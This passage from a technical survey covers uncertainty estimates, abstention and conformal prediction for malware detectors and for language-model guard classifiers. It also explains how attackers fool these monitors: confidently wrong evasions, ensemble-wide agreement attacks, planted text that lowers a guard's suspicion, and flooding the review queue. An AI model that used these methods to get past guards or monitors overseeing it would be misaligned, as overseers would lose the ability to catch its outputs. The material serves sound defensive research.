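The component shouldn't decide automatically in either case that averages 0.5, but it should handle the two differently. When all five models output 0.5, another model using the same features would probably not help. The component needs a different kind of evidence, such as from running the file in a *sandbox*, an isolated machine where it can do no harm. When the models give conflicting scores, the file may belong to a new malware family or be an unusual kind of legitimate software. An analyst should look at it, and the developers should add it to the training data with the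 correct label.

The last row is the dangerous case because every measure is close to zero, even though all five models are wrong if the file is harmless. These measures detect doubt and disagreement, so they miss any error that all the models make confidently.

### Where the disagreement comes from

In Bayesian statistics, a model's parameters have a probability distribution, which shows how plausible each setting is given the training data. An ideal prediction would average the predictions from all the settings, weighted by plausibility. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large neural network, so researchers approximate it.

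One approximation that takes little computation uses *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training to stop it memorising the examples. If the developers leave dropout on after training, each pass over the same file uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the answers indicates uncertainty. A simpler method is to use *deep ensembles*, where the developers train the same network several times from different random starting points and compare the results.

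Running several models takes more computation than running one. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) describes the extra computation as massive for models that read a program's raw bytes, and proposes measuring the stability of language-model agents' reasoning about the program instead. A *prior network* avoids the extra computation because it is a single network trained to imitate an ensemble's spread of answers. However, its training requires examples from outside the normal training data, and samples of future malware are not available. Yumlembam and colleagues used artificially altered files as a substitute, and their prior network did worse than an ensemble of ten networks when the test files differed from the training files.

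An ensemble also reveals little about uncertainty if its members are too alike. Kumar, Chawla and Mukhopadhyay (2021), in *Towards Improving the Trustworthiness of Hardware based Malware Detector*, trained each member on a different random sample of the data. This produced useful disagreement among decision trees but very little among support vector machines, a simpler type of model that tends to learn nearly the same boundary from each sample.

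### Ensembles in malware detection

Malware detectors need extremely low false-positive rates. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) tested whether ensembles help achieve them, using two large public collections of Windows files. The larger, from Sophos, had a test set of 4.2 million files.

Nguyen and colleagues first found that earlier researchers had measured detection rates incorrectly. Those researchers had picked the threshold that gave the desired false-positive rate on the test set, but a real developer has to choose a threshold before seeing the files it will apply to. Setting the threshold on separate data sometimes changed the detection rate at a given false-positive rate by more than 30% in relative terms.

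With this corrected, an ensemble of five neural networks detected 80% of the malware in the Sophos collection at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, compared with 69% expected from earlier methods. The networks differed only in their random starting points. In the earlier example of a million files, 1,000 of them malicious, this detector would raise about 800 true alarms and ten false ones if the files resembled the Sophos collection.

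Most of that gain came from averaging the five scores, which doesn't require anyone to measure uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding the uncertainty measures to the score:

adjusted score = average score + α₁ × mutual information + α₂ × expected entropy

with α₁ and α₂ chosen to detect as much malware as possible at the target false-positive rate. This and two more elaborate versions raised the neural networks' detection rate from 80.2% to at most 80.5%. The adjustment was more useful for a weaker ensemble of decision trees. With a target of 0.1%, the unadjusted ensemble had an actual false-positive rate of 0.149%, and the best adjustments brought this just under the target while detecting slightly more malware.

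Uncertainty was a better guide to which files an analyst should examine. Wrong verdicts tended to have high uncertainty, and so did files from malware families missing from the training data. But only 363 of the 200,000 test files came from these new families, so an analyst who started with the most uncertain files might still have to examine many from known families. A Bayesian version of logistic regression, another simple model, mostly failed to show higher uncertainty for new families.

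Kumar and colleagues obtained a clearer separation with a different kind of detector, which looks for malware in the behaviour of a device's hardware. They trained ensembles on some programs and tested them on others. An ensemble of decision trees using records of how a processor changed its voltage and speed rejected about 95% of the unfamiliar programs and under 5% of the familiar ones.

The method failed on a second dataset, which contained counts of low-level events inside the processor. Malicious and harmless programs produced such similar counts that the ensemble was as uncertain about familiar programs as about new ones. Kumar and colleagues measured the entropy of the models' votes, which doesn't show how sure each model was. Five models that all give probabilities close to 0.5 may split their votes three to two, which looks like real disagreement. Rejecting uncertain verdicts still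 raised the F1 score (an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low) to 95%, but the detector found less of the malware.

### Conformal prediction

Unlike these measures, *conformal prediction* comes with a guarantee. It turns a model's scores into a set of labels that contains the true label at a chosen rate. The method uses a *nonconformity score*, α, which measures how unusual an example would be if it had a particular label. For a forest of decision trees, α could be the share of trees that vote against the label.

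1. Train the model on part of the labelled data and keep the rest for calibration.
2. Calculate α for each calibration example, using its true label.
3. For a new file, try each possible label in turn and calculate α as if that label were correct.
4. Compare the result with the *n* calibration examples that have the same label:

   p-value = (1 + number of calibration examples with α at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

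5. Include in the set every label whose p-value is above a chosen error rate ε.

The guarantee is then

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − ε

The guarantee holds if the new file and the calibration examples with its true label are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new file's α is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance that it is among the most unusual 5% is at most 5%. An inaccurate model still satisfies the guarantee, but often by returning both labels, which leaves the file unclassified.

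Suppose a detector has 999 malicious and 999 harmless calibration files. When it tests the label "malicious" on a new file, 29 of the malicious files are at least as unusual as the new one, so the p-value is 30/1,000, or 0.03. For the label "harmless", 299 of the harmless files are at least as unusual, so the p-value is 0.30. With ε = 0.05, the prediction set contains only "harmless", and the component can let the file through. With ε = 0.01, the set contains both labels, so the component should abstain. If both p-values were below 0.01, the set would be empty, which would suggest that the file resembles neither group.

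A 95% guarantee can also be weaker than it sounds. In the earlier example, 999,000 of the million files are harmless, and the sets for up to 5% of these could omit the true label. That is nearly 50,000 harmless files, compared with 1,000 malicious files in total. A developer could choose a much smaller ε, but more sets would then contain both labels.

The larger difficulty is the assumption of exchangeability. Malware authors keep changing their programs, so this year's files aren't interchangeable with last year's, and an attacker who designs a file to fool the detector breaks the assumption deliberately.

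### Rejecting verdicts as malware changes

Researchers call the gradual change in malware and legitimate software *concept drift*. Transcend, a framework published in 2017, used the failure of exchangeability as a warning. An ordinary classifier labels each file, and Transcend uses the p-value only to judge whether to trust that label, an approach called *conformal evaluation*. If very few known malicious files are as unusual as one the classifier has labelled malicious, the file is probably unlike those the classifier was trained on. Transcend remains a standard point of comparison, for example in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026).

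The original version had to retrain the classifier once for every training example. In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. They also thought the first evaluation was too easy because it simulated drift by joining two separate collections of apps, creating a much more abrupt change than occurs naturally.

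One version of their replacement, Transcendent, sets aside a single group of calibration examples and needs 11.5 processor hours. Another divides the training data into ten parts, uses each in turn for calibration, and accepts a verdict only if most of the ten resulting evaluators accept it. In both versions, the developers set each label's minimum p-value by searching for the thresholds that give the highest F1 score on accepted verdicts while rejecting less than 15% of all verdicts.

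Barbero and colleagues trained a classifier on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on each month of the next four years. The full collection had about 233,000 harmless apps and 26,000 malicious ones. Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing in under a year.

| Version of Transcendent | Average F1 without rejection | Average F1 on accepted apps | Average F1 on rejected apps |
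|---|---|---|---|
| One calibration group | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Ten parts, majority vote | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Faster approximation of the original Transcend | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0 |

Rejecting apps based on the classifier's own probabilities hardly helped. It lowered the average F1 from 0.41 to 0.39 with one calibration group, and raised it only from 0.46 to 0.53 with ten parts.

The F1 scores of 0 in the last column mean that the classifier would have caught none of the malware among the rejected apps, which is a good reason to reject them. Barbero and colleagues conclude from these scores that the classifier would have been wrong about every rejected app, but F1 doesn't count harmless apps correctly labelled harmless. Transcendent rejected harmless apps too, so some of its rejections may have been unnecessary.

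The share of rejected apps also rose each year. The F1 of 0.95 covers only the apps that the system did not reject, and a classifier in this state needs retraining. Developers can at least learn this from a rising rejection rate before the errors do damage.

On malicious PDF files, where the data changed little, the classifier's own probabilities worked much better. Yumlembam and colleagues found the same pattern with Windows files. They trained on EMBER, a public collection from 2017 and 2018, and chose each rejection threshold to balance the share of correct verdicts accepted against the share of wrong ones rejected. On other files from EMBER, a threshold on the calibrated probability accepted 96 of 1,496 wrong verdicts, while the best entropy measure from the neural-network ensemble accepted 233. The probability threshold also accepted more of the correct verdicts.

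They then tested the EMBER-trained detector on mostly *packed* programs, whose code is compressed or encrypted until they run. Malware authors pack programs to hide them, and legitimate companies do it to protect their software. Accuracy fell from over 99% to 72%. Conformal evaluation accepted 22.8% of the wrong verdicts when its nonconformity score was based on the detector's probabilities, and 16% when the score was the ensemble's entropy.

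That is a real improvement, but the detector would still be confidently wrong about roughly one packed file in 22 (16% of its wrong verdicts). On a collection of newer files from 2019 and 2020, however, the same detector was still 99.2% accurate. How far uncertainty measures can be trusted therefore depends on what has changed about the files, and a test on slightly newer data may reveal very little about their reliability.

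### Language-model guards

A language-model guard reads a prompt or a response and classifies it as safe or unsafe. It gives its verdict as a word, but the developers can recover a confidence from the raw scores, *z*, that the model assigned to the two possible words:

P(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) ÷ (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve datasets. The best guard for prompts, WildGuard, had an average expected calibration error of 14.4%, and the best for responses, MD-Judge, had 11.4%. Researchers usually consider anything above 10% poor. Several guards, including WildGuard, gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, so a rule that sent low-confidence verdicts to a person would have missed many of the errors.

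Calibration was worse under attack. On prompts that used jailbreaks, WildGuard's F1 score was 92.8% but its ECE was 34.9%, so a guard can classify prompts well even when its confidence scores are unreliable. These were ready-made jailbreaks rather than attacks aimed at the guard's confidence.

Liu and colleagues also gave the guards inputs with no content. WildGuard rated a single space as safe with 99.5% confidence, while one version of Aegis-Guard gave it a 29% chance of being safe. Llama Guard's confidence depended heavily on the user's prompt even when it was supposed to judge the chatbot's response. When the researchers replaced the response with a space, Llama Guard gave it a 62% chance of being safe if the prompt had been safe and 29% if it hadn't.

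Standard corrections helped only a little. Temperature scaling reduced WildGuard's average ECE on prompts from 14.4% to 14.0%. *Contextual calibration*, which measures a guard's bias on an empty input and corrects for it, improved five of the six guards tested on prompts but raised WildGuard's average ECE to 24.1%. No correction brought any guard's average ECE below 10%. The guards date from 2024 or earlier and detect harmful content, so results may differ for newer models and prompt-injection detectors.

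An agent might instead write in its report that it is 95% sure a file is harmless. The model generates that figure as text, and it may not match the model's internal probabilities, so it needs its own calibration test. Earlier work cited by Liu and colleagues found that larger language models were better calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. Those results don't show that a stated percentage tracks correctness when an agent analyses malware. It would be unwise to use such percentages to decide whether a person checks the verdict until a developer has compared them with outcomes on similar files.

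### Abstention as a policy

Measuring uncertainty protects a system only once someone has decided how to respond to it. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes abstention as turning wrong outputs into missing ones, which the rest of a system can handle more easily. The paper's monitor, SPROUT, combines several uncertainty measures and needs no access to the classifier's internals. In tests across 35 datasets, it rejected a large share of the wrong predictions, and in some cases all of them.

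If a component's probabilities are calibrated, it can choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Let *p* be the probability that a file is malicious. Allowing the file has an expected loss of *p* times the loss from missed malware, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) times the loss from blocking a harmless file. The component should abstain and send the file for review when both exceed the loss from a review.

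Suppose missing malware costs 1,000, wrongly blocking a file costs 50 and a review costs 10. The component should then allow files with *p* below 0.01, block those above 0.8, and send the rest for review. The limit for allowing a file is stricter than the limit for blocking one because missing malware costs 20 times as much as blocking a harmless file. A badly calibrated score puts files on the wrong side of these limits. If a detector reports 0.005 for files that are malicious 5% of the time, it will allow files it should have sent for review.

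The EMBER test by Yumlembam and colleagues shows what abstention can achieve when the data are stable.

| | Every verdict accepted | Uncertain verdicts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Files decided automatically | 310,000 | 281,122 |
| Wrong verdicts among them | 1,496 (0.48%) | 96 (0.03%) |
| Malicious files labelled harmless | 798 | 77 |
| Files sent for review | 0 | 28,878 |

The detector avoided 94% of its errors by deciding only 91% of the files and sending the rest for review. But only 1,400 of the 28,878 files sent for review had wrong verdicts, so reviewers would confirm about 20 correct verdicts for every error they caught. This is partly because, when choosing the threshold, the researchers gave equal weight to the percentage of correct verdicts accepted and the percentage of wrong ones rejected, although there were about 200 times as many correct verdicts. A team with few analysts would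 choose a threshold that rejected fewer verdicts, even though more errors would get through.

In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) tried to build this trade-off into the training. Their Android detector learns by trial and error to choose between "harmless", "malicious" and "reject". It gets a small reward for rejecting an app it would have misclassified and a large penalty for rejecting one it would have got right. In tests with rejection, its F1 score averaged over time was 14.5 points higher than the best comparable classifier's, but the gain varied widely between settings, with a spread of 12.9 points.

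They also tested a version trained only to classify, and varied the number of apps set aside each month. On apps from 2022 and 2023, described by a detailed set of features, the average F1 score was 61% with none set aside, 64% with 100 a month and 75% with 400 a month. Four hundred is about 9% of the apps, so many errors remained even with a fairly generous allowance for review.

Reviewers' capacity usually limits how many inputs a component can reject. Barbero and colleagues report that Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day, well below the 80 that an average company can label, according to an earlier estimate. But their collection contained only about 140 apps a day. McFadden and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 10,000 apps a day reach Google's app store, and rejecting 15% of those would produce up to 1,500 reviews a day. Google can afford more analysts than an average company,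 but few other organisations could review that many.

Most rejected files therefore have to go to other software first. A sandbox can run them, and a slower detector can examine features that the first detector ignored. When a verdict affects a person, the system can choose a milder response. Barbero and colleagues suggest that a website could make the owners of doubtful accounts solve a CAPTCHA, and ask for proof of identity only when the classifier is confident that an account is fake.

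Somebody also has to decide whether the system holds or releases a file while it waits for review. Holding it interrupts someone's work if the alarm is false. If the system releases it, abstaining has the same immediate effect as calling the file harmless, and malware may run before anyone looks at it.

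## Can an attacker manipulate the uncertainty estimate?

Abstention stops an attack only if the attack leaves the component uncertain. It might, because a file altered to evade detection may look unlike anything in the training data. But the component calculates its uncertainty from the same input as its verdict, and the attacker controls that input.

### Do malicious inputs look unfamiliar?

Malware not designed to fool a particular detector often does look unfamiliar, as Nguyen and colleagues found with new malware families. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) got similar results with Android apps in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*. Detectors trained on one collection, Drebin, did much worse on another, VirusShare. A detector called DeepDrebin was only 64% accurate on VirusShare, but variational Bayesian inference, which draws the network's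 parameters from learned probability distributions instead of using fixed values, raised this to 83%. On newer apps from a third collection, accuracy fell sharply as entropy rose, so high entropy was a useful warning.

Inputs designed to fool a model can still score as familiar, meaning similar to its training data. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested measures familiarity by comparing the network's internal representation of an image with those of training images that have the same label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked images scored as more familiar than the originals, although the attack was not designed to evade the detector. This can happen because the attack searches for an image that the network assigns to the wrong class, and the internal representation of such an image can resemble those of training images in that class.

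Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021) found in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* that uncertainty rose with the strength of an attack on images, but only where the network's prediction was starting to change. Where the network stayed confident, measuring how closely an image resembled its predicted class detected attacks better than uncertainty did.

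Tuna and colleagues combined these measures and reached ROC-AUC scores of up to 99%. This score is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. But they tested the measures against five well-known attacks, none of which was designed to evade them. The closeness measure also resembles the familiarity detector that Carlini and Wagner evaded.

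### Confidently wrong, or uncertain about everything

In an *overconfidence attack*, the attacker makes the component confident in a wrong verdict, so that nobody reviews it. In an *overload attack*, he makes it uncertain about harmless inputs, so that reviewers run out of time.

Suppose an ensemble of five models sends a file for review whenever the file's predictive entropy is above 0.3 bits. The table shows a malicious file as the attacker alters it.

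| Stage of the attack | Probabilities from five models | Average | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0 | Blocked |
| Three models fooled | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.97 bits | 0.89 bits | Reviewed |
| All five fooled | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 0 | Allowed |

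The finished attack has the same entropy as the original file and produces no disagreement among the five models. An analyst would have noticed the half-finished version if the attacker had submitted it. But an attacker with his own copy of the product, like the intruder Sophos found, can keep changing the file until all five models agree and submit only the last version.

For an overload attack, the attacker starts with a harmless file and stops at the middle row. This may be easier, since a harmless file has no malicious function to preserve and he only has to fool some of the models. He might not need to know anything about the models, because anyone can pack a harmless program, and packed programs were unfamiliar enough to confuse the detector that Yumlembam and colleagues tested.

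An attacker can also ruin the uncertainty estimate without changing any verdicts. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) studies this kind of attack. Suppose a component gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 50 are wrong, and sends the 100 most uncertain for review. If those 100 include 40 of the errors, only ten errors remain among the 900 verdicts it acts on. If an attacker then makes the component less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong, all 100 reviewed verdicts may be correct. The other 900 would then contain all 50 errors, an error rate of 5.6%, compared with 5% with no review. Accuracy across all 1,000 verdicts would still be 95%, so a developer who monitors only accuracy wouldn't notice. To do this much damage, though, the attacker would need to control a large share of the inputs.

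### How much harder is it to fool the estimate too?

The hardest of the ten detectors for Carlini and Wagner to beat was one that measures uncertainty with dropout. It runs the network about 30 times with dropout on and calculates

U(x) = average of |F(x)|² − |average of F(x)|²

Here F(x) is the list of class probabilities from one run, and |·|² is the sum of the squares of a list's entries. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is zero. The detector rejects an image if U exceeds a threshold.

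The detector that Carlini and Wagner beat only at their second attempt caught 75% of attacked images of handwritten digits and 95% of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs when the attacker didn't know about it. Their second attempt left U out of the calculation. They made several copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of parts switched off, and searched for an image that all the copies would put in the same wrong class. U is close to zero when all the copies make the same mistake, so the attacker gets low uncertainty without aiming for it.

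The attack did need larger changes to the images. For digits, the average size of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is nearly enough for a person to notice. For CIFAR-10, the changes grew about fivefold but were still invisible. Attacked digits also fooled a separately trained network 90% of the time, or 98% if the changes were about 15% larger. Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". The need for larger changes would protect a malware classifier much less, because changes to a program don't have to be invisible.

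Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, made low uncertainty an explicit goal. For an input *x*, they searched for the smallest change δ that met two conditions:

- confidence in the wrong label at x + δ is above 0.95
- uncertainty at x + δ is no higher than at x

The attack targeted a *Gaussian process classifier*, which labels an input by its similarity to training examples. Its uncertainty changes smoothly with the input, which makes the search for an adversarial input easier than with a Bayesian neural network. The data consisted of spam and pairs of similar images, such as threes and eights. The attack succeeded every time, although the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948.

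Requiring low uncertainty as well as high confidence only slightly increased the changes the attack made to the input. On the spam data, the average change per feature was 0.006 when Grosse and colleagues aimed only for high confidence and 0.008 when they also required low uncertainty. For the two pairs of digits, the difference was at most 0.001.

The same altered inputs also fooled Bayesian neural networks that the attack hadn't used. These networks often gave wrong answers with high confidence and low uncertainty. When Grosse and colleagues tried Carlini and Wagner's standard attack instead, the networks' uncertainty was generally high for wrong answers. Testing only with the standard attack would therefore have made uncertainty look like a good defence.

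Grosse and colleagues conclude that such measures can't serve as a defence. Their experiments were small, using only two classes at a time and a Gaussian process classifier tuned on 750 examples. They also changed features directly, so some of the altered spam might not correspond to an email anyone could write.

A defender can try to calculate how much an attacker would have to change to cause a confident mistake. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) gives a bound on this, measured by the number of features changed. The bound suits a component that abstains when it is unsure, because reviewers can still catch its low-confidence mistakes. However, Gaussian process classifiers don't scale well, so Grosse and colleagues had to choose small tasks, whereas malware detectors learn from hundreds of thousands of files.

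### Android malware

Li and colleagues tested uncertainty estimates against altered malware. They built six versions of each of four Android malware detectors. One version had no correction, and the other five each used temperature scaling, dropout, variational Bayesian inference, an ensemble of ten networks, or a weighted ensemble.

The attacker had no copy of these 24 detectors and instead attacked a substitute, a slightly smaller network that used the same features as DeepDrebin. The researchers produced 1,100 altered malicious apps with each of two attacks and tested them on all 24 detectors. The stronger attack combined several searches for the change that would most increase the substitute's error. One search moved malware towards regions of feature space where harmless apps are common, so the result should look familiar to a detector. The other attack, *mimicry*, copied features from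 harmless apps.

| Detector | Version | Detection rate without attack | Under the stronger attack | Under mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | Uncorrected | 96% | 0% | 66% |
| DeepDrebin | Ensemble | 96% | 0% | 65% |
| MultimodalNN | Uncorrected | 98% | 0% | 88% |
| MultimodalNN | Ensemble | 97% | 0% | 88% |
| DeepDroid | Uncorrected | 92% | 85% | 86% |
| DeepDroid | Ensemble | 93% | 91% | 90% |
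| Droidetec | Uncorrected | 98% | 66% | 89% |
| Droidetec | Ensemble | 99% | 81% | 96% |

All six versions of DeepDrebin and all six of MultimodalNN missed every app altered by the stronger attack and rated the apps almost certainly harmless. Since every app in this test was malicious, the expected calibration error is 1 minus the average probability of malware. The error was 1.000 for most versions, so their average probability was below 0.0005. If that is the average of ten equally weighted networks, no network can have averaged above 0.005, which leaves almost no disagreement to detect.

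Temperature scaling made DeepDrebin slightly less certain, with an average probability of 0.008. The average entropy was therefore at most 0.07 bits, so the rule in the earlier example would send few of these apps for review. The attacker got this result with a substitute model and without trying to lower the uncertainty.

DeepDroid did much better because it reads the sequence of low-level instructions in an app, which the attack wasn't designed to disguise. Li and colleagues didn't find an effective way to generate altered apps that target DeepDroid, Droidetec or MultimodalNN directly, so the table shows only how well an attack on one kind of detector transfers to others, not whether DeepDroid would withstand an attack aimed at it.

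Still, the result suggests that an ensemble would work better if it combined different models instead of copies of one. On the apps altered by the stronger attack, DeepDrebin was always wrong and the uncorrected DeepDroid was right 85% of the time. The two models therefore disagreed on about 85% of these apps, whereas ten copies of DeepDrebin agreed on the wrong answer. An attacker who knew about both models would have to fool them with the same file, which is harder but may well be possible. DeepDroid also makes more mistakes in ordinary use, missing 8.5% of malware compared with DeepDrebin's 3.9%, so sending disagreements for review would include some ordinary files as well.

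Language-model detectors probably have the same weakness. Crawford and McClure's search rewarded planted text for lowering the detector's probability of malice even after the detector had accepted it, so the search favoured text that the detector accepted with high confidence. The guard models that Liu and colleagues tested were badly calibrated even without such an attack.

### Ensembles trained to resist attack

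The ensembles in those tests were trained only on unaltered apps. In *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, Li and Li (2020) also trained some on malware altered to evade detection. They used apps from Drebin and a newer collection, AndroZoo, and described each app by 10,000 yes-or-no features. Their strongest attacker had full access to the model and repeatedly tried several search methods, each time continuing from the result that caused the largest error. The table shows the share of 800 altered malicious apps that each model still detected, along with its false-positive rate on unaltered apps.

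| Model | Drebin: detected under attack | Drebin: false positives | AndroZoo: detected under attack | AndroZoo: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| One network trained on attacks | 63% | 3.7% | 19% | 2.1% |
| Ensemble trained on attacks | 36% | 5.0% | 37% | 4.3% |
| More varied ensemble, also trained on attacks | 51% | 3.7% | 30% | 3.7% |

Every model detected at least 96% of the malware before the attack. Training on attacks clearly helped, but using an ensemble improved the result on AndroZoo and worsened it on Drebin. Li and Li's theoretical analysis allows for both outcomes. If the members' errors tend to go in the same direction, the ensemble's error can be no lower than the best member's error divided by the number of members. The analysis sets no upper limit on the ensemble's error if the members are vulnerable.

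The increase in false positives is serious. At the false-positive rates on Drebin, the more varied ensemble would raise about 37,000 false alarms on the million files in the earlier base-rate example, compared with about 3,200 for the ordinary network.

Li and Li also submitted 800 altered apps to VirusTotal, which runs more than 70 antivirus scanners. Before the changes, all but about eight of the apps had set off at least 24 scanners. Afterwards, most set off fewer than 25, but none evaded every scanner. The attacker had built these apps against the more varied ensemble, so they fooled many commercial products he had no access to. Kaspersky's scanner was among those hardly affected, while McAfee's and Symantec's did worse.

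Some of this apparent evasion may have come from breaking the apps. Li and Li tried to run ten of the altered apps in an emulator. They excluded two whose originals didn't run either. Of the other eight, three ran, two installed but failed to run, and three wouldn't install. Malware that doesn't run is no use to an attacker, so the success rates of these attacks are probably too high.

These experiments reported verdicts but not uncertainty, so a system that could abstain might have sent some of the wrong verdicts to review. But an attack that maximises a model's error pushes it towards confident mistakes, because the usual measure of error is largest when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

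### Conformal prediction against an attacker

Conformal prediction assumes that new files are exchangeable with the calibration files. A malware author breaks this assumption by repeatedly altering a file until the detector's prediction set contains only "harmless", because the author has then chosen the file for its result.

Suppose the error rate ε is 1%. At most 1% of ordinary malicious files then get a set that leaves out "malicious". If an attacker made 500 versions of his program and each had an independent 1% chance of such a set, the probability that at least one would succeed is

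1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

The guarantee still holds for a malicious file picked at random, but the attacker sends only a version that worked. Versions of the same program aren't fully independent, so the true figure could be lower. It could also be higher, because the attacker can use the detector's scores to guide the search instead of trying versions at random.

In 2022 Gendler and colleagues proposed *adversarially robust conformal prediction*, which combines conformal prediction with randomised smoothing. It covers changes up to a chosen distance *d*. In outline:

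1. Choose a nonconformity score between 0 and 1. For each file *x* and possible label *y*, average the score over many copies of *x* with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Call the average a(x, y).
2. Convert it to z(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(a(x, y)).
3. Use unattacked calibration files to find a cutoff *q*, so that the true label of a new unattacked file has *z* no higher than *q* with probability at least 1 − ε.
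4. For a file that an attacker may have altered, include every label whose *z* is no higher than q + d/σ.

The cutoff is raised by d/σ because, with smoothing, moving a file by a distance *d* can raise its value of *z* for any label by at most that amount. A true label that was below the original cutoff before the attack therefore stays below the raised cutoff afterwards, so the original guarantee holds for any change up to the distance *d*.

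The drawback is that the sets get larger. To see how much larger, suppose that *z* is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both labels, centred on 0 for the true label and 3 for the wrong one. For ε = 5%, the cutoff *q* is 1.645.

| Distance covered | Unattacked files whose set includes the wrong label | Average number of labels in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary conformal prediction) | 9% | 1.04 |
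| 0.5σ | 20% | 1.18 |
| σ | 36% | 1.36 |
| 2σ | 74% | 1.74 |

Every file whose set contains both labels has to go for review. In this example, covering changes of size σ roughly quadruples the share of such files, and the extra reviews are needed even when nobody attacks. In practice the sets are larger still, because the defender has to estimate the averages from a limited number of noisy copies and allow for the error.

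Increasing σ would reduce the extra term but, as with ordinary smoothing, it would also lower accuracy. For malware, the distances are very large. Li and Li's strongest attack changed about 45 features on average when it targeted the more varied ensemble. Each feature is 0 or 1, so 45 changes amount to a distance of √45, or about 6.7. With σ = 0.5, the cutoff would have to rise by 13.4, and nearly every set would contain both labels. To limit the rise to 1, σ would have to be 6.7, and noise that strong would obscure features whose values are only 0 or 1.

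Even within the distance *d*, the guarantee assumes that the file was exchangeable with the calibration files before the attacker changed it, which may not be true of a file from a new malware family. A prediction set with both labels also always satisfies the guarantee, so an overload attack can succeed without violating it. The raised cutoff makes such an attack easier.

### Flooding the review queue

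Suppose a component receives 100,000 inputs a day and sends 1% of them, or 1,000, to a team that can review 1,500 a day. An attacker can use up the spare capacity by adding 500 inputs that all go to review, only 0.5% of the day's inputs. He needs to add more if he can't reliably make the component uncertain.

| Share of the attacker's inputs that go to review | Inputs needed per day | Share of all inputs |
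|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 4.8% |
| 1%, the same as ordinary inputs | 50,000 | 33% |

The last row describes an attacker who sends ordinary inputs without trying to cause uncertainty. An attacker whose inputs all go to review needs only a hundredth as many inputs.

The team falls behind if the attacker adds more than 500 uncertain inputs a day. If the attacker adds 2,000, the team can review only 1,500 of the day's 3,000 cases. Suppose that 100 of the usual 1,000 cases are malicious and that reviewers choose cases at random. They will miss about 50 of those malicious inputs a day. If the system releases unreviewed inputs, those 50 get through. If it holds them, it also holds about 450 harmless inputs from legitimate users, and the backlog grows by 1,500 cases a day.

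Real teams may have less spare capacity than this one. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which incident-response teams often faced false-positive rates above 50% (presumably the share of alerts that were false) and called this the main problem with their tools.

Raising the uncertainty threshold, the obvious response to an overload attack, sends fewer cases to review but may also let through an evasive file that was previously uncertain enough to be reviewed. An attacker can therefore use an overload attack to prepare for a less polished evasion attack, which might fool only some of an ensemble's members.

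A better response is to limit how many reviews any one sender can use, and to review near-identical files as a group. The component still checks every input, which avoids the main problem with rate limits on a security monitor. But the team must decide what to do with a sender's cases once he has used up his share. If the system releases them, an attacker can fill his quota with harmless files and then send the malicious one. Holding them is safer, but it would delay a legitimate company that sends a lot of unusual software. An attacker can also spread his inputs over many accounts and vary the files, but the flood then takes more resources.

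## What do counterfactual tests reveal before deployment?

A detector can score well on a test set and be well calibrated for the wrong reason. Suppose all the malware in a collection is packed and none of the harmless software is. A model that learns to recognise packing will classify every file in the collection correctly, and no uncertainty measure will show a problem. After deployment, it will miss unpacked malware and block legitimate packed programs.

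A *counterfactual test* can find this mistake by comparing the detector's behaviour on two inputs that differ in only one factor. The tester chooses that factor and states in advance what should happen to the verdict.

### When the verdict should change

If someone repackages a malicious file without altering what it does, the detector should still flag it. If someone removes the malicious part and leaves the rest intact, the detector should stop flagging it. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, define both cases for models that look for security flaws in source code. Let g(x) be the true label of an input *x*, and t(x) the edited input:

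verdict should stay the same: g(t(x)) = g(x)

verdict should change: g(t(x)) ≠ g(x)

A good detector gives the correct label before and after either edit. Testers need both kinds of edit, because a detector that flags everything never changes its verdict and so passes every test in which the verdict should stay the same. For packing, this means testing four versions of a program:

| File | Correct verdict | Detector that recognises malicious behaviour | Detector that recognises packing |
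|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, packed | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Malicious, unpacked | Flag | Flag | Allow |
| Harmless, packed | Allow | Allow | Flag |
| Harmless, unpacked | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The collection in the example contains only packed malware and unpacked harmless software, so it can't distinguish the two detectors.

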